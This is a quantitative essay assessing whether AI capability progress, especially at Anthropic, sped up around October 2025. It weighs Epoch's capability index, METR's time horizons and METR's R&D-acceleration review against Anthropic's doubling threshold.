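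In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten the trend with a score of 174. At 14 points a year, a line from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025 would have reached about 168 by that month, and a line from o3's 147 in April 2025 would have reached about 169. Fable 5.2 was five to seven points ahead, which is four to six months of progress at that rate. That is a large lead for one model, but it would take several such models to establish a new slope.

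### How much the agreement proves

Ho and colleagues also compared their scores directly with METR's horizons. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both, and tested it on the rest:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The capability score C accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks with enough data. The formula gives a doubling time of 6.4 months at the pace before April 2024 and 3.3 months at the later pace. METR's own figures are about seven months and 3.6 months.

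The researchers chose the 3.69 to fit METR's horizons, which partly explains the match in months. It doesn't explain the match in the ratio, because one constant can't create a bend. The 38 benchmarks in the *Rosetta Stone* paper didn't include METR's horizons, and the two measures shared no inputs at that stage. The ECI now includes those horizons, so the agreement about 2024 is stronger evidence than any agreement about 2026 would be.

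The two analyses are not fully independent, because they use many of the same models and both rely mainly on tasks with checkable answers. They are good evidence that AI improved at such tasks about twice as fast after 2024, but not that its improvement at less well-defined work sped up as much.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The measures seemed to diverge in April 2026. Many people saw METR's time horizon estimate of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview as a leap, while critics put the model close to the existing trend on the ECI.

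The leap in the 50% horizon is less clear than it looked. Two months earlier, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. Doubling every 3.6 months would have raised the record to between 17 and 18 hours, so 16 hours would be on trend. The true figure may be much higher, but METR had too few long tasks to tell.

The 80% horizon did jump, from a little over one hour to about four. This is a 3.4-fold increase, while the trend predicts about 1.5-fold. Part of the jump is probably noise in the result for the earlier model, Opus 4.6. If every model's curve were given the same slope, its 80% horizon would be 95 minutes, and the rise to four hours would be about 2.5-fold.

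*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that the score on Anthropic's internal index rose from about 153 to 161 in those two months, a gain that had previously taken about six months. This is compatible with the critics' view, because Anthropic's index compares the model with the company's earlier ones, whereas the ECI's trend follows the best model from any company. If Anthropic had been behind OpenAI, the same model could be far above Anthropic's trend but close to the industry's.

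### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on the latest speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens.

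thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reproduces METR's summary of what it saw. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, computing power used in training, gains in algorithmic efficiency, headcount, spending on agents and staff surveys. Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive.

METR's main calculation compares the growth of Anthropic's index scores before and after October 2025.

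| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same under alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for October 2026 | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

METR's overall judgement applies only to well-specified tasks and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as the baseline. It is based on all the evidence METR saw, so its range is wider than the confidence interval for the index alone. METR's team members still disagree about how to interpret that evidence.

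METR notes that its estimate would be too high if Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, if factors other than AI deserve more credit, or if the index overstates progress because it concentrates on checkable tasks. The estimate would be too low if some growth rates are still rising, or if the index understates practical gains, as it may in mathematics. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's observation that growth in mathematics scores has not sped up much, even though AI has begun solving famous open problems.

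### The evidence outsiders can't see

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of this material had several plausible interpretations, so another reader might have drawn different conclusions from it. METR concedes that the public has to rely on METR's judgement much more than is ideal.

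ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports the reply of Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster.

The unpublished evidence deserves some weight, because METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration and changed its mind after seeing the data. But it can't make the estimate more precise for outsiders, who have only the index scores, a few interview excerpts and METR's word that the rest supports the same conclusion.

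The gap matters most for working out what caused the acceleration. METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, translate this into progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. That fits a calculation on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. But the 1.7 depends on the 80%, which outsiders can't test because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it.

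In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the newest internal model sped up their own work about 12 times, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Employees gave the answers little thought, and a researcher who finishes one part of the work sooner may still have to wait for experiments to run.

### A threshold of two

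The figure matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. Using the fastest earlier rate avoids a comparison with a slow period, which would exaggerate the speed-up.

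In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of two. 80,000 Hours reports that METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project, believes that Anthropic has crossed it. Anthropic first told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to 80,000 Hours, the company said in a later filing that it had crossed the threshold, judging by its current pace and what it expects from its next models.

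The benchmark scores alone can't show whether progress has passed the threshold of 2, because the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Results of 1.97 and 2.03 are statistically indistinguishable. A company that waits for a clear reading above 2 before tightening its security could be many months late, so it matters that the policy refers to *expected* progress.

### One step or a steeper line

Anthropic's released models alone can reasonably be read as showing one jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. METR's data also covers three newer models that Anthropic had not released, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Their training finished between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Adding unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from 1.7, the figure Anthropic had published, to 1.9.

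Newer models make such a difference because a one-time jump and a faster pace look alike at first. The table compares a steady pace of 29 points a year with the old pace of about 15 points a year plus a single jump of seven points in the sixth month.

| Months after October 2025 | Gain with a steeper line | Gain with one step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 6 | 15 | 15 |
| 9 | 22 | 18 |
| 12 | 29 | 22 |

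The two accounts predict the same score right after the step. Their predictions differ by about four points three months later, which noise in a few scores could hide, and by seven points after another three months. Models 2 to 4 fall in this later period, and their scores kept rising too quickly for the old pace to have resumed after Mythos Preview.

A jump followed by a smaller acceleration remains possible. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos fits well if the slope afterwards is 1.63 times the old one. If the new slope begins ten weeks later, to allow time for a new model to affect research, the ratio is 1.69. Opus models alone appeared to improve by 34.8 points a year, faster than the larger Mythos models. That can't continue for long, because the smaller models would overtake the larger ones. dprkay suggests that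 Anthropic has been using Mythos models to train the Opus ones, which would produce a temporary catch-up.

### Larger training runs and more spending

80,000 Hours considers the philosopher Toby Ord's objection the strongest. Ord argues that Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain. Without that gain, progress since October 2025 is only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

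*Rosetta Stone* estimates that doubling the training computation adds about 2.8 ECI points. Mythos Preview gained about eight points in two months, while the old trend predicts between two and three. To explain the extra five or six points, its training run would have had to use about four times as much computation as the trend implied. This estimate is rough, because a point on Anthropic's index may not equal a point on the ECI and the effect of computation varies between model families. But it makes Ord's reading plausible for Mythos.

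Faster growth in training computation is a poor explanation for the whole year's acceleration. Steady exponential growth in computation produces a straight line on the index, so computation would have to grow faster to bend the line upward. Adding 14 points a year to the index's growth would take about five extra doublings of training computation each year, an additional factor of 32. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration.

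The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the index scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part Anthropic allowed it to publish. That is a fair defence of METR, but it doesn't show Ord misread the scores. Going by the published evidence alone, an outsider has good reason to put the acceleration between 1.4 and 1.9.

Spending on people and agents is harder to rule out. As dprkay points out, two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring, and one called it the biggest factor. dprkay guesses that the number of capabilities researchers is growing 1.5- to 2-fold a year. Spending on agents fits more than one explanation, because a company that buys more agent time is both spending more and using more AI. If that spending is driving progress, the pace depends on whether the company can afford to keep increasing it.

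METR thinks that factors other than AI played a large role in the acceleration in late 2025. According to 80,000 Hours, METR reasons that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted.

### Catching up with OpenAI

When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration shrank to 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations for the difference, which are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

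nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers another explanation. In 2024 the record score on the ECI sped up because OpenAI's models did, while Anthropic's showed no such change. Anthropic's own line then bent in late 2025, by about the same factor of two. Each company has had one speed-up, so the industry's pace has not doubled twice. nostalgebraist suspects that the break METR found is the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, reaching Anthropic a year later.

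The scores Anthropic released for its index in December 2026 allow a rough check of whether progress has sped up. The pace below is the difference between two models' scores divided by the time between the models' releases.

| Company | Earlier pace | Later pace |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 24 points a year (GPT-4o to o3) | 17 points a year (o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Anthropic | 16 points a year (Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet) | 23 points a year (Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5.2) |

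OpenAI's progress was fast early on and Anthropic's was fast later, as nostalgebraist's account predicts. Each figure uses only two models, and the later periods are long enough that they could mask a slow 2025 followed by a fast 2026. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in February 2026, but there was no matching change in the ECI.

An industry-wide trend can speed up even if no company changes its pace. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives revenue as an example. OpenAI's revenue grew three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's grew tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total increased, combined growth rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Similarly, the record on a capability index rises faster when a company whose models are improving more quickly takes the lead.

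Anthropic won't necessarily slow down once it has caught up in this sense. OpenAI's faster pace continued for more than a year after its break, and Anthropic has since passed OpenAI on its own index, 179.4 to 176.4. The two explanations differ mainly in their predictions. If reinforcement learning produced a one-time gain, progress should continue in a straight line, but if AI is speeding up its own development, the line could get steeper with each generation.

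The acceleration began around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours, so agents could have caused it. But Anthropic could also have been expanding its reinforcement learning then. OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily too, so if agents are the main cause, OpenAI's progress should speed up a second time. The public scores don't yet clearly show this.

### What further data would show

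Later models from the same line are the most useful evidence. On Anthropic's index, Fable 5 scored 169.9 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 in November, a rise of about 23 points a year. This is close to halfway between the old pace of about 15 and the 29 that METR's estimate implies. An error of two points in each score would change the result by about seven points a year, enough to match either rate.

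Six more months of results should partly settle whether progress has sped up. The table shows where Anthropic's best released model would stand in May 2027, starting from Fable 5.2.

| Pace after November 2026 | Points a year | Expected score in May 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the old pace after a one-off step | 15 | 187 |
| About 1.5 times the old pace | 22 | 190 |
| About 1.9 times the old pace | 29 | 194 |

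With five models in those six months, a standard error of about 5 points a year would be enough to distinguish 15 points a year from 29. Distinguishing 22 from 29 would take about a year. Anthropic's strongest internal model already scored 186.3 in November, but it should be compared with earlier internal models, because released models always lag behind internal ones. Mixing the two would make progress appear to speed up where the internal scores begin.

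To test cleanly whether progress has sped up, analysts should keep October 2025 as the breakpoint and publish their forecasts before the scores come out. They should use the same benchmarks throughout, date every model by the end of its training and compare models of similar size. Anthropic could help by disclosing, after a delay, how much computation it used to train each model, so that outsiders could adjust for unusually large runs as Ord tried to do.

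Internal scores from OpenAI and Google would help most in identifying the cause. Researchers at both companies use AI agents, but the companies adopted large-scale reinforcement learning at different times from Anthropic. If scores at all three companies started rising faster in the same few months of 2025 and 2026, better agents would be the more likely cause. If each company's scores started rising faster after it expanded reinforcement learning, nostalgebraist's explanation would fit better.
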